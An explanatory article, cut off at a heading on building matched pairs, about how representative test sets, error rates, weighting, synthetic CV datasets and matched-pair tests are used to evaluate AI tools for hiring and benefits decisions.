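# Representative test sets for checking AI used in hiring and benefits decisions

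## High-impact decisions, test sets and the meaning of "representative"

Employers use software to score job applicants, and public agencies use it to work out who qualifies for a benefit or whose claim needs a closer look. Before such a system goes into service, testers can run it on a set of cases with known answers and count how often it goes wrong, and for whom. The cases stand in for the people the system will later affect. Specialists disagree about how closely the cases must resemble those people, and about what conclusions a good result supports.

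The term "high-impact AI" comes from US federal policy and appears in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several interests, including civil rights, privacy, critical infrastructure, and access to employment and to critical government services. Such a system remains high-impact even if a human reviews its output. The memorandum also lists uses that count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular one does not. These include screening candidates for federal jobs, adjudicating requests for benefits and detecting fraudulent claims.

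The definition is legally binding only on federal agencies in their own use of AI. It does not cover private employers or state welfare offices, though other laws may. It also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, such as a program that compares a claimant's income with a threshold. A model that has learned from past claims which ones to query counts as AI, however simple it is. The phrase can still describe a private employer's tool as accurately as an agency's.

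One such tool scores job applicants from their CVs and form answers, and a recruiter reads only the applications above a cut-off. Another works for a benefits agency and comes in two versions, one that determines whether a claimant is eligible and one that flags claims for investigation. When counting mistakes, it matters a good deal whether a "yes" gives someone an opportunity or a burden. A wrong "yes" from the hiring tool gets someone an interview, but a wrong "yes" from the flagging tool may leave a family waiting for money while an investigator works through the file.

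A test set is a collection of cases that developers keep apart from training and use only to measure performance. The separation matters because a model can do well on examples it was trained on without having learned anything that applies to new ones. In the federal memorandum reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to make sure that vendors do not train their systems directly on the test data. It allows agencies to test a vendor's model without seeing inside it, either by submitting cases and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

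The target population is the people about whom the system will make or inform decisions. Developers commonly split past records at random and keep one part for testing. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that this test set is representative of the original records, which may or may not resemble the people the system will be used on. If the records are applications for office jobs in Chicago from 2023, the employer can learn very little from the test set about warehouse applicants across the country in 2026. The statistician David Hand, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, suspected that the assumption of a match between the records and the target population is wrong more often than right.

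Each case in a test set also needs a label, the recorded answer used to judge whether the system's output is right. For the hiring tool, the label might be a recruiter's rating or a manager's review of the person a year into the job. For the benefits tool, it might be a caseworker's determination or an investigator's finding. All of these are proxies for the correct answer, and some exist only for people selected by an earlier decision, a problem called selective labels. For example, a firm has no performance reviews for applicants it rejected.

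### What "representative" can mean

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published a series of papers on how people use the phrase "representative sampling". They found nine meanings across newspapers and government documents, scientific writing, and the literature of statistics. According to *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021), they found more confusion among the statisticians than among the journalists. The first meaning was praise for one's own data, which they put as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray." Three of the others are directly relevant to testing AI.

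A sample can be a miniature of the population, with the same make-up as the whole. If 12% of applicants are over 55, so are 12% of the test cases. This is probably what most people mean by "representative". But a population has many characteristics, and a sample that matches it on some will differ on others. Ochsner repeats a calculation with only eight characteristics, including sex, marital status, region, occupation and income, each divided into a handful of categories. These give 57,600 combinations, so even one person for each would require a sample larger than most test sets, and one person is hardly enough. A sample can therefore be a miniature only in certain respects. A test set may match the applicants on age and sex but differ greatly from them on disability, or on the share of people with a degree from abroad.

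A sample can also be called representative if it covers every group, whatever each group's share of the population. Kruskal and Mosteller require at least one member of each group. One member is too few to measure an error rate, and in machine learning coverage has come to mean having enough cases from each group to judge performance on it. Chasalow and Levy cite a proposal by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji for "user-representative" sets, with equal numbers from every subgroup.

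A test set built as a miniature of the applicant pool can give a different accuracy figure from one built for coverage. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of a majority that makes up nine-tenths of the applicants, and for 75% of a minority that makes up the other tenth. Its accuracy is 93% on a miniature of the applicants and 85% on a test set with equal numbers from each group. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the true shares can convert the second into the first by weighting the groups. But unless the miniature is very large, it will contain few minority cases, so its estimate of the 75% accuracy that ought to worry the employer will be imprecise.

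The remaining sense is the absence of selective forces, which means that nothing about a person made them more or less likely to end up in the sample. Random selection is the standard way to achieve this. A great advantage of it is that it also protects against imbalances in characteristics that nobody thought to check, or could check. This protection holds only on average, so any single random draw can still be lopsided. Statisticians have since relaxed the requirement of equal chances. A design may deliberately give members of a small group a better chance of selection, provided that the designer knows the chances and corrects for them afterwards.

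Selection can bias a large sample as easily as a small one. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, describe a 1998 Dutch household survey in which interviewers spent a second month pursuing people who had not answered. This raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%, but it brought in more of the kinds of people who were already answering. People with at least one parent born abroad made up 15.0% of the full sample, but only 12.9% of respondents after one month and 12.5% after two.

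Schouten and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the requirement. The strong version requires every person to have the same probability of responding, which no one can verify because each person either responds or doesn't, and does so only once. The weak version requires the average probability to be the same across the categories of a given variable, such as age or region. Researchers can test this one variable at a time. The same issue arises with an employer's archive of past applications, which includes only people who heard about the job and completed the form, and with a benefits agency's archive of investigated claims, which includes only claims that someone found suspicious.

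A test set can therefore be representative in one sense but not in another. An employer that draws 1,000 of last year's applications at random has sampled that year's pool without selective forces and has something close to a miniature of it, but the sample may include only 15 people from a small minority. If the employer instead collects 200 applications from each of five groups, it has coverage but no longer has a miniature. Ochsner sensibly concludes that representativeness belongs to a particular estimate and not to a data set as such, since the same data may mislead on one question and serve well for another. Kruskal and Mosteller would have reserved the word for random sampling and related methods, and only alongside a description of the procedure. Chasalow and Levy are more permissive about its meaning but conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". That seems right, since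 anyone who uses the word should also state which population the test set represents and in what respects.

### Counting selections and errors

The simplest measures of fairness need no labels at all. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or passes. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job and the tool recommends 120 of the men and 66 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

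impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For the women this gives 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, provide the usual threshold for the impact ratio. Under their four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The ratio for women in the example is below 0.8. If the tool had recommended 72 women, six more than it did, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and would have met the threshold. The rule is a rule of thumb for noticing a disparity, and an employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can still defend the procedure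 as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The rule's official standing is in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, wants to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By the commission's account, this would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. One website article, TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, reports a two-to-one vote for rescission on 8 December 2026 that left in place liability for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The impact ratio is a simple division, and people will still calculate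 it whatever happens to the threshold.

Its more serious weakness is that it ignores whether the tool picks the right people. An employer who chose at random would get ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. Checking the quality of the selections requires labels showing who should have been selected, which can also be used to calculate error rates.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, that 200 of them are suitable according to the labels, and that the tool recommends 250, of whom 150 are suitable. Then:

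- The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the tool misses: 50 of 200, or 25%.
- The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it recommends: 100 of 800, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of its recommendations that are right: 150 of 250, or 60%.

The tool gets 85% of all 1,000 cases right, which is its overall accuracy. A tool that recommended nobody would score 80%, only five percentage points lower.

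The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern the same 100 mistaken recommendations. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who are recommended. Precision is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, so it measures how far a recruiter can trust a recommendation. Which error does the harm depends on the tool. A hiring tool harms job applicants through false negatives, when nobody calls a good candidate, while a tool that flags benefits claims for investigation harms honest claimants through false positives.

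### Why the measures conflict

In general, no tool can have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and precision for every group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 30% of claims in Group A and 10% in Group B contain a serious error. In each group, the tool finds 80% of these claims, and 80% of its flags are correct. The false negative rate and precision are therefore the same for both groups, but the tool wrongly flags about 8.6% of the claims without a serious error in Group A and 2.2% in Group B.

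| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 100 |
| True cases that the tool finds | 240 | 80 |
| All flags | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 20 |
| People with nothing wrong in their claim | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 2.2% |

A blameless claimant in Group A is nearly four times as likely to be investigated as one in Group B, even though nothing in the tool singles out Group A for harsher treatment. Group A has more true cases, so it gets more flags. A fifth of all flags are wrong, and in Group A the wrong ones fall on a smaller pool of blameless people.

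Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into a formula. With p for the true rate in a group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If a tool has the same precision and false negative rate for two groups, but the share of true cases, p, differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ. This follows from the definitions. The true cases that the tool finds make up p × (1 − false negative rate) of a group, and precision determines how many wrong flags accompany them. Dividing the wrong flags, as a share of the group, by the share of people who are not true cases, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

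The formula also shows the trade-offs involved in closing the gap. If the agency requires a false positive rate of 5% in both groups and still wants to find 80% of the true cases, precision becomes 87% in Group A and 64% in Group B. An investigator would then have reason to take a flag on someone from Group B less seriously. If the agency instead keeps precision at 80% and lowers Group A's false positive rate to Group B's 2.2%, the tool would find only about 62 of Group A's 300 true cases. A better tool with 95% precision in both groups would wrongly flag far fewer people, with false positive rates of 1.8% and 0.5%. Group A's rate would still be almost four times Group B's, because that ratio depends only on the true rates.

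Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be classified as high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk classification was about equally likely to be right for either group. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when the true rates differ this much, a score that is equally precise for both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

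*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result for tools that give probabilities instead of flags. It shows that three conditions can hold together only when the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of true cases. The first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 are true cases. The other two require balance. True cases must have the same average score in both groups, and people who are not true cases must also have the same average score in both groups.

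This follows from simple algebra. Let p be the share of true cases in a group, x their average score, and y the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, and hence p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same as well, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of those two special cases. The same limit applies when people assign the risk scores, so an agency that replaced its tool with caseworkers would still face it.

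Selection rates add a further conflict. If the table described a hiring tool, with suitable applicants as the true cases, Group B's impact ratio would be 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33, far below four-fifths, even though the tool would miss suitable people equally often in both groups. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates were a reasonable aim in employment, where the law may require something like them, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Someone has to decide which measure fits which decision, because even a representative test set can't settle that. Nor can it make the 30% and 10% figures reliable if the labels behind them are wrong.

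### Five views of adequate evidence

Some laws now require tests of this kind, but people who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about what evidence should satisfy an employer, an agency or a court. Some think a test set should match the population the system will affect, so that the error rates carry over to that population. Advocates of matched-pair tests would rather give the system two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the outputs. Others would first check whether the labels measure what the decision is supposed to be about. Others trust evidence from live use, because it involves real applicants and claimants. Some critics deny that a test score, however good, can justify such decisions about individuals.

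## The case for test sets that match the affected population

An error rate is an average over the people in the test. If a hiring tool makes more errors on CVs with long gaps, its error rate will be higher for an employer whose applicants often have such gaps than for one whose applicants rarely do. Supporters of population-matched testing conclude that an error rate measured on other people is of little use until someone has shown that the differences between the two groups don't matter.

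Differences between the people a model is tested on and the people it affects often matter. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on census data from one US state at a time to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested each model on the other states. Accuracy varied a good deal between test states, as did the gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000, and either could rise or fall. When the researchers adjusted a model to remove the gap in the state it was trained on, the gap could reappear in another. Everyone in the data had answered the same survey questions, and applicants to two different employers probably differ more than the people in these state samples did.

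This view is attractive because it requires few assumptions. If testers draw cases at random from the affected population and compare the tool's output with the right answer for each, their estimate of the tool's performance is sound whatever its weaknesses are, including ones nobody has thought of. Wadekar and Reiter (2023) formalize this in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* by treating the model's prediction for each person as a fixed fact about that person, like height. The only randomness is then in who is sampled, which the sampler controls. Anyone who relies on a test with different people must also assume that the tool's errors don't depend on the ways in which the two sets of people differ. That assumption is very hard to check for an opaque commercial model.

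### Drawing the sample

A representative test set starts from a specific decision. A question such as "which applicants for our US warehouse jobs next year will a recruiter see?" identifies the people to sample, while "does the tool work?" is too vague. Those people have not applied yet, so testers have to use recent applicants as stand-ins. Ding and colleagues found that, for predicting income, relying on data from an earlier year was less risky than relying on data from another state. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, and its gap between racial groups hardly changed, but those four years included no recession.

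The testers next need a list to sample from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. For an employer, this is the record of everyone who applied, including people a recruiter rejected at a glance. For a benefits agency, it is the register of all claims, not just the ones it investigated. If no list exists, as with a new benefit, a large public survey can take its place. The American Community Survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year, and federal law requires them to answer, so it has less non-response than most surveys. But it contains no CVs or claim forms, so the testers must get those elsewhere.

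Because a random draw will include few members of a small group, samplers divide the population into groups, or strata, and draw at random within each. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, did this with census records from California, crossing three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories to get 54 strata. Drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size produces a sample that matches the records in age band, sex and race. But Native Americans make up only 0.9% of the people in these records, so a proportional sample of 1,000 would still contain about nine of them. Testers who want an error rate for that group need to include more of its members than a proportional sample would.

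Some arithmetic shows what this buys. Suppose that two groups make up 90% and 10% of an employer's 100,000 applicants, and that the tool is wrong about 5% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller. A proportional sample of 2,000 has 1,800 people from the larger group and 200 from the smaller. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's estimate and the true figure, and for an error rate p measured on n cases it is

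standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The smaller group's standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or 2.5 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 12% or 18%. If the testers instead take 1,000 people from each group, the smaller group's standard error falls to 1.1 points, while the larger group's rises only from 0.5 to 0.7. This is usually worthwhile, although comparing the two groups reliably takes more cases than measuring either one.

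Every sampled case needs a label, and labeling tends to be the expensive step. An employer has ratings only for the applications that a recruiter read, so someone has to read and rate the others in the sample. Testers who drop the unread applications instead change the population the test set represents without disclosing it.

Testers sometimes cannot get a test set that matches the affected population. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) studies models that value homes for property tax, where testers can check a valuation only if the home has sold. The researchers first compared sold homes with all assessed homes and found no significant differences in key characteristics. Then, in ten randomly chosen counties, they gave extra weight to sales in neighbourhoods where few homes sell. The results kept the same direction in all but one case, and 80% of the estimates remained statistically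 significant. This is reassuring about differences between neighbourhoods, but it does not show whether the homes of people who never move are harder to value than others on the same street.

### Weighting the results

With 1,000 people from each group, simple counting gives the wrong overall error rate. The tool makes 50 errors in one group and 150 in the other, which is 200 in 2,000, or 10%. Weighting each case by one divided by its probability of selection corrects this. Each sampled member of the larger group then represents 90 applicants, and each sampled member of the smaller group represents 10.

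weighted error rate = total weight of the wrong cases ÷ total weight of all cases

= (50 × 90 + 150 × 10) ÷ (1,000 × 90 + 1,000 × 10) = 6,000 ÷ 100,000 = 6%

So the tool will be wrong about 6% of applicants, not 10%. The error rates within the two groups stay at 5% and 15% because everyone in a group has the same weight. Oversampling makes the overall figure slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.63 percentage points compared with 0.53 for the proportional sample. The same method works for a false negative rate, but both totals then include only suitable people.

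Wadekar and Reiter tested the method on a population whose answers they knew in full. They pooled three years of a US survey on drug use, which gave them 116,761 people, and drew 500 samples of 10,000. Each sample included about a quarter of the people over 65 but only 6% of those under 50. They trained models on four-fifths of each sample to predict who had used illegal drugs in the past year, and tested them on the remaining fifth. Across the whole population, a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, found 47.7% of the drug users. The unweighted test estimated this share at 42.6% and the weighted test at 47.8%. A random forest, a more flexible model, found 46.0% of the drug users. The unweighted test estimated 39.9% and the weighted test 44.4%, so weighting closed most of the gap.

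How much weighting changes an estimate depends on how unequal the weights are. In two real surveys used by Wadekar and Reiter, weighting lowered the estimated share of true cases found from 71% to 63% in one and barely changed it in the other, where the weights were much more equal.

Weighted and unweighted scores measure performance on different populations. Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, trained two models to predict diabetes from a US health survey that deliberately oversamples older adults. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. Unweighted, both models scored 0.782. Weighted to the US population, one scored 0.830 and the other 0.809, although the margins of error overlapped. They advise using weighting as a robustness check. If the two scores agree, the simpler, unweighted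 score is enough.

Weighting can't make up for the absence of a group whose members had no chance of entering the sample. The weighted figure also describes only the population that the list or survey covers. An employer whose applicants differ from that population needs to adjust the figure again to match its own group shares, which works only if the tool behaves the same way within each group in both populations.

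Many surveys also sample in clusters, such as neighbourhoods or hospitals. People in a cluster resemble one another, so the formula above understates the standard error. Clusters cause a second problem when testers split the data at random, because a model may do well on a person in the test set partly from having trained on others in the same cluster. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend putting each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. An employer would likewise keep all of one person's applications in the same set.

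### What a gap between groups means

Even with perfect sampling and weighting, a difference in results between groups is open to interpretation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible predictor will generally perform differently for groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose a tool is wrong about 2% of clear-cut benefits claims and 20% of borderline ones, whoever makes them. If 10% of one group's claims are borderline and 40% of another's, the error rates are 3.8% and 9.2%. The second group's error rate is more than twice the first's, even though the tool treats similar claims alike.

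Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a weighted comparison to the raw one. Testers can reweight the second group's claims to match the first group's mix of clear and borderline cases, and in this example the gap disappears. An agency needs both results because the raw rates show how many mistakes each group will suffer, and the weighted rates help show why the rates differ.

They also warn about unrepresentative data. If a case's chance of entering the data depends on both the outcome and something else about the person, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how cases were selected. The file of investigated claims has this problem if caseworkers were quicker to suspect some people than others. This is a real limitation of the view, because such files are often the only labelled data an agency has.

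### Documentation and separation from developers

A test set built this way is useful to other people only if they know how it was built. Without the selection probabilities, nobody can calculate the 6% from the 10%. Oh and colleagues note that standard machine-learning practice often removes the columns that record those probabilities.

Researchers are not always careful with the word "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced data sets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. About 61% described their data as covering different groups or conditions, and 14% as a miniature of some population. Around 9% just asserted that their data were representative, the "take my word" usage that Kruskal and Mosteller had complained about four decades earlier. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want the creators of a data set to state its purpose, the original population,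 the sampling method and what they mean by "representative". The EU's AI Act also places data-quality duties on the providers of high-risk systems.

The last step is to keep the test cases from the tool's developers, who might otherwise tune the tool to those cases without meaning to. Testers can still document the test set by publishing the sampling plan, the weights for each group and the labelling instructions, but they have to withhold the cases.

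### From UCI Adult to Folktables

Research on fairness long depended on a single small file of census data. UCI Adult has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The data was obviously old, but the income threshold caused a subtler problem. About 76% of people earned less than $50,000 in 1994, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model can easily be accurate on a group in which nearly everyone has the same label. A standard model was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, which made it seem to work better for groups that were less likely to earn over $50,000. Equalising the groups' selection rates reduced accuracy considerably more at thresholds near $25,000, closer to the median income, than at $50,000.

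Folktables, a software package, builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey for every state and Puerto Rico, for each year from 2014 to 2018. The national income task for 2018 covers 1,664,500 people. Another task, predicting which low-income people under 65 have public health insurance, is closer to benefits decisions, but its label records who has coverage, not who is entitled to it.

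More data did not shrink the differences between groups. On the 1994 data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of the white people who earned above $50,000 and 46.5% of the Black people who did. On the 2018 data, it was 66.5% and 51.7%, a slightly wider gap, although inflation had made $50,000 a much lower threshold by then. Ding and colleagues attribute this to persistent social inequality and to the impossibility of predicting incomes perfectly from a few census answers.

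Folktables was intended for comparing methods, not for certifying tools. According to its documentation, testing on data with few members of a group may create an illusion of "checking a box" for fairness. Folktables was built to replace an older dataset, but its data is aging too. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) still used Californian incomes from 2018 for its fairness experiment.

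### PopResume

Census records don't include CVs, and real CVs seldom state the applicant's race or gender. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to overcome both problems by generating CVs from population statistics. Their data set has 60,884 CVs for five US occupations: 17,632 for registered nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and auditors, and 5,910 for construction labourers.

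No single source records all the characteristics they needed, so they split the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each full combination of characteristics, into four factors:

P(profile | job) = P(gender, race, age, state, education | job) × P(experience | all of these, job) × P(first name | gender, age) × P(surname | race)

Each factor has its own source.

| Part of the profile | Source |
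|---|---|
| Gender, race, age, state and education | American Community Survey, 2023 |
| Years of work experience | Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows US households over time |
| First name | Social Security Administration name records |
| Surname | US Census surname statistics, 2010 |

Yu and colleagues did not need to model the first factor because they sampled real survey respondents in each occupation. To estimate experience, they reweighted the household panel to resemble the larger survey, trained a model to predict years of work, and added random variation to the predictions. They kept experience between zero and the person's age minus 18.

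PopResume assumes that first names depend only on gender and age, not on race, education or state, and that surnames depend only on race. But real first names often signal race, and field experiments on hiring discrimination have relied on this. PopResume gives a Black woman and a white woman of the same age first names from the same pool, so its CVs probably contain a weaker signal of race than real ones do.

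A set of rules then turned each profile into a CV with fictional schools and employers, and with descriptions of duties drawn from a fixed pool for each job. Yu and colleagues had language models read a job description and a CV and score the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. They also tested models that read images, using pictures of the CVs with and without a synthetic photograph of the applicant.

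#### Splitting the effect of gender

The analysis goes beyond average scores because US law treats a difference that arises from job-related qualifications differently from one that arises from a stand-in for race or sex. It begins with the total effect, which is how much the average score would change if women were men and everything that depends on gender changed accordingly. This divides into a direct effect and an indirect one. The direct effect is the change in score if gender changed but education, experience, names and state stayed as they would be for women. The rest is indirect, and has two parts:

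- The qualification path runs through education and years of experience.
- The proxy path runs through names and state.

Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so the size of the effect through each path depends on which one changes first. Yu and colleagues calculated the effects in both orders and averaged them. They counted an effect as real if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Three results for text CVs, rounded to one decimal place, show how the parts can combine. Positive numbers indicate an advantage for men.

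| Job and model | Total | Direct | Qualification path | Proxy path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.0 | −6.2 |
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.1 (interval includes zero) | 0.8 | 0.1 (interval includes zero) |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (interval includes zero) | −0.9 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

Among the teachers, men scored a point higher than women. Qualifications accounted for almost all of the difference, which an employer might be able to defend. Among the software developers, an auditor who compared average scores would have found no difference between men and women, because the effects that made up the difference offset each other.

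The experiment had 120 cases, covering five jobs, three CV formats, two characteristics (gender and race) and four models for each format. In 80 of them, the CV had no photograph and did not state the applicant's gender or race. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of those 80, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out in 6 of the 120 cases. Although six is a small number, chance is unlikely to explain at least four of them, because their direct effects were much too far from zero.

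The models included Mistral 7B and GPT-4o as well as those in the table. All are older than the leading models of late 2026, and most are far smaller. The counts are therefore poor evidence about the tools an employer would buy now, but better evidence that averages can hide offsetting effects.

The 49 direct effects are hard to interpret, for reasons that don't apply to the total effects. The models saw only text, which the rules produced from names, state, age and qualifications, so gender could affect the score only through those details. A "direct" effect must therefore be an effect of those details that the analysis failed to assign to them, although Yu and colleagues take the direct effects to show that models infer gender or race from the rest of the CV and then use it. The analysis used coarse categories, sorting first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, and putting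 associate's and bachelor's degrees in a single band. If more of the men in that band have bachelor's degrees, a difference in qualifications will appear as direct discrimination. The data also contain few men with typically female names, and the direct effect depends on how such men would score. That may be why the direct and proxy effects for the accountants are so large and so nearly opposite.

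The results with photographs are easier to interpret because a face gives a model information about gender that is neither a qualification nor one of the listed proxies. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of gender in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the advantage the model InternVL2-8B gave male construction labourers rose from 0.07 points to 7.2.

#### How representative is it?

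Yu and colleagues describe PopResume as population-representative. This is accurate in one respect, because within each job, men and women differ in age, education and region much as they do among the younger US workforce. Attaching names to CVs at random would not reproduce these differences.

However, the population is employed people aged 18 to 44, while a hiring tool scores applicants. Employed people have already passed some employer's selection. Job seekers include the unemployed, people returning after years of caring for children, and people changing occupation, who may not resemble the current workforce. The age limit also excludes most of the workers whom US age-discrimination law protects, since that protection starts at 40.

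The documents are less representative than the profiles. Every CV follows the same template and shows one job after another from the end of education, with no gaps. A tool that mishandles long gaps or unusual layouts could therefore pass this test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rule-generated text misses such features of real careers. They also say they have not checked whether their method recovers the true amount of bias, and suggest trying it on models with a known bias planted in them.

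PopResume also doesn't label which of these fictional nurses would be good at the job, so testers can compare scores between groups but cannot calculate a false negative rate. That is a large omission for anyone who thinks error rates from a test set should carry over to the affected population.

### Malt's synthetic profiles

An employer or job platform with real applications could avoid many of these problems, but privacy law restricts what it can share with outside testers. Malt, a freelancing platform, has tried a compromise, described in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reduced 660,000 real freelancer profiles and 124,000 project records to general patterns, including 134 occupations and the skills that go with each, and had a language model write new profiles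 and project descriptions from those patterns. The published set contains 4,019 synthetic profiles, 200 project descriptions and 200 short search queries, but no real person's record. It also has 669 "twins", copies of profiles that differ only in gendered wording, for matched-pair tests.

Unlike PopResume, it has labels. A second language model rated how well every profile suited every description and query, producing 1,607,600 ratings on a six-point scale. Three members of the research team checked 80 of these ratings. The model's rating was within one point of a human's 87% of the time, and the humans' ratings were within one point of each other 86% of the time. That is good agreement, but the check covered only a tiny fraction of the ratings and left out the short queries.

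Jouanneau and colleagues compared the synthetic profiles with an equal number from the live platform. The synthetic profiles were longer, averaging 142 words and word fragments against 114, but they had fewer paragraphs and a smaller vocabulary, about 22,000 items against 33,000. A tool that mishandles rare terms or odd formatting will therefore encounter fewer of them in this set than in real use. The jobs are mostly white-collar technology roles, in five European languages, so the set would represent warehouse applicants poorly. Jouanneau and colleagues caution that the set is not an audit of a hiring system and that good results should not count as evidence that a model is fair.

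The main evidence that the synthetic data is realistic comes from training a search model called Arctic Embed. The model was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked freelancers in real past interactions. It scored 0.42 before further training, 0.57 after training on real data and 0.54 after training on the synthetic data, so the synthetic data produced 80% of the improvement. This is impressive, but it shows the data's value for training, not for testing. On the synthetic project descriptions, the model scored 0.72 without further training. An employer who took that figure as a forecast would have greatly overestimated the model's performance on the real platform, where it scored 0.42. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the synthetic ones rate a person's skills against a project and the real ones record what happened on the platform.

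## The case for matched-pair tests

A representative sample of applicants can show that a tool scores men above women, but the employer still has to find out why. Yu and colleagues tried to divide such gaps into parts with PopResume, but the parts they called direct discrimination were hard to interpret. A matched-pair test avoids this problem because its two applications are identical apart from the name or other signal being tested. If the tool reliably gives the same file the same score, only that signal can explain a difference between the two.

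Advocates of matched-pair tests think the most important question is whether an applicant's perceived race affects an employer's decision. An employer that lets it affect decisions treats people unequally even if its selection rates match across racial groups, and comparing those rates would not reveal the unequal treatment.

### Fictitious applicants

Matched-pair testing is older than screening software. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Half had white-sounding names and half had African American-sounding ones. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

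In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 108 large firms. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each firm, each in a different county, and aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. One member of each pair, chosen at random, had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones.

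Because each firm received hundreds of applications, the researchers could also compare firms. The 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

Kline and colleagues randomly assigned work histories, schools and ages to the applications in each pair, because a recruiter who received the same CV twice under different names would have noticed. The resulting differences within pairs cancel out on average but add noise. Software that scores each application separately can't detect duplicates, so testers can submit thousands of pairs that are identical except for the name, without wasting a recruiter's time.

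### Building the pairs

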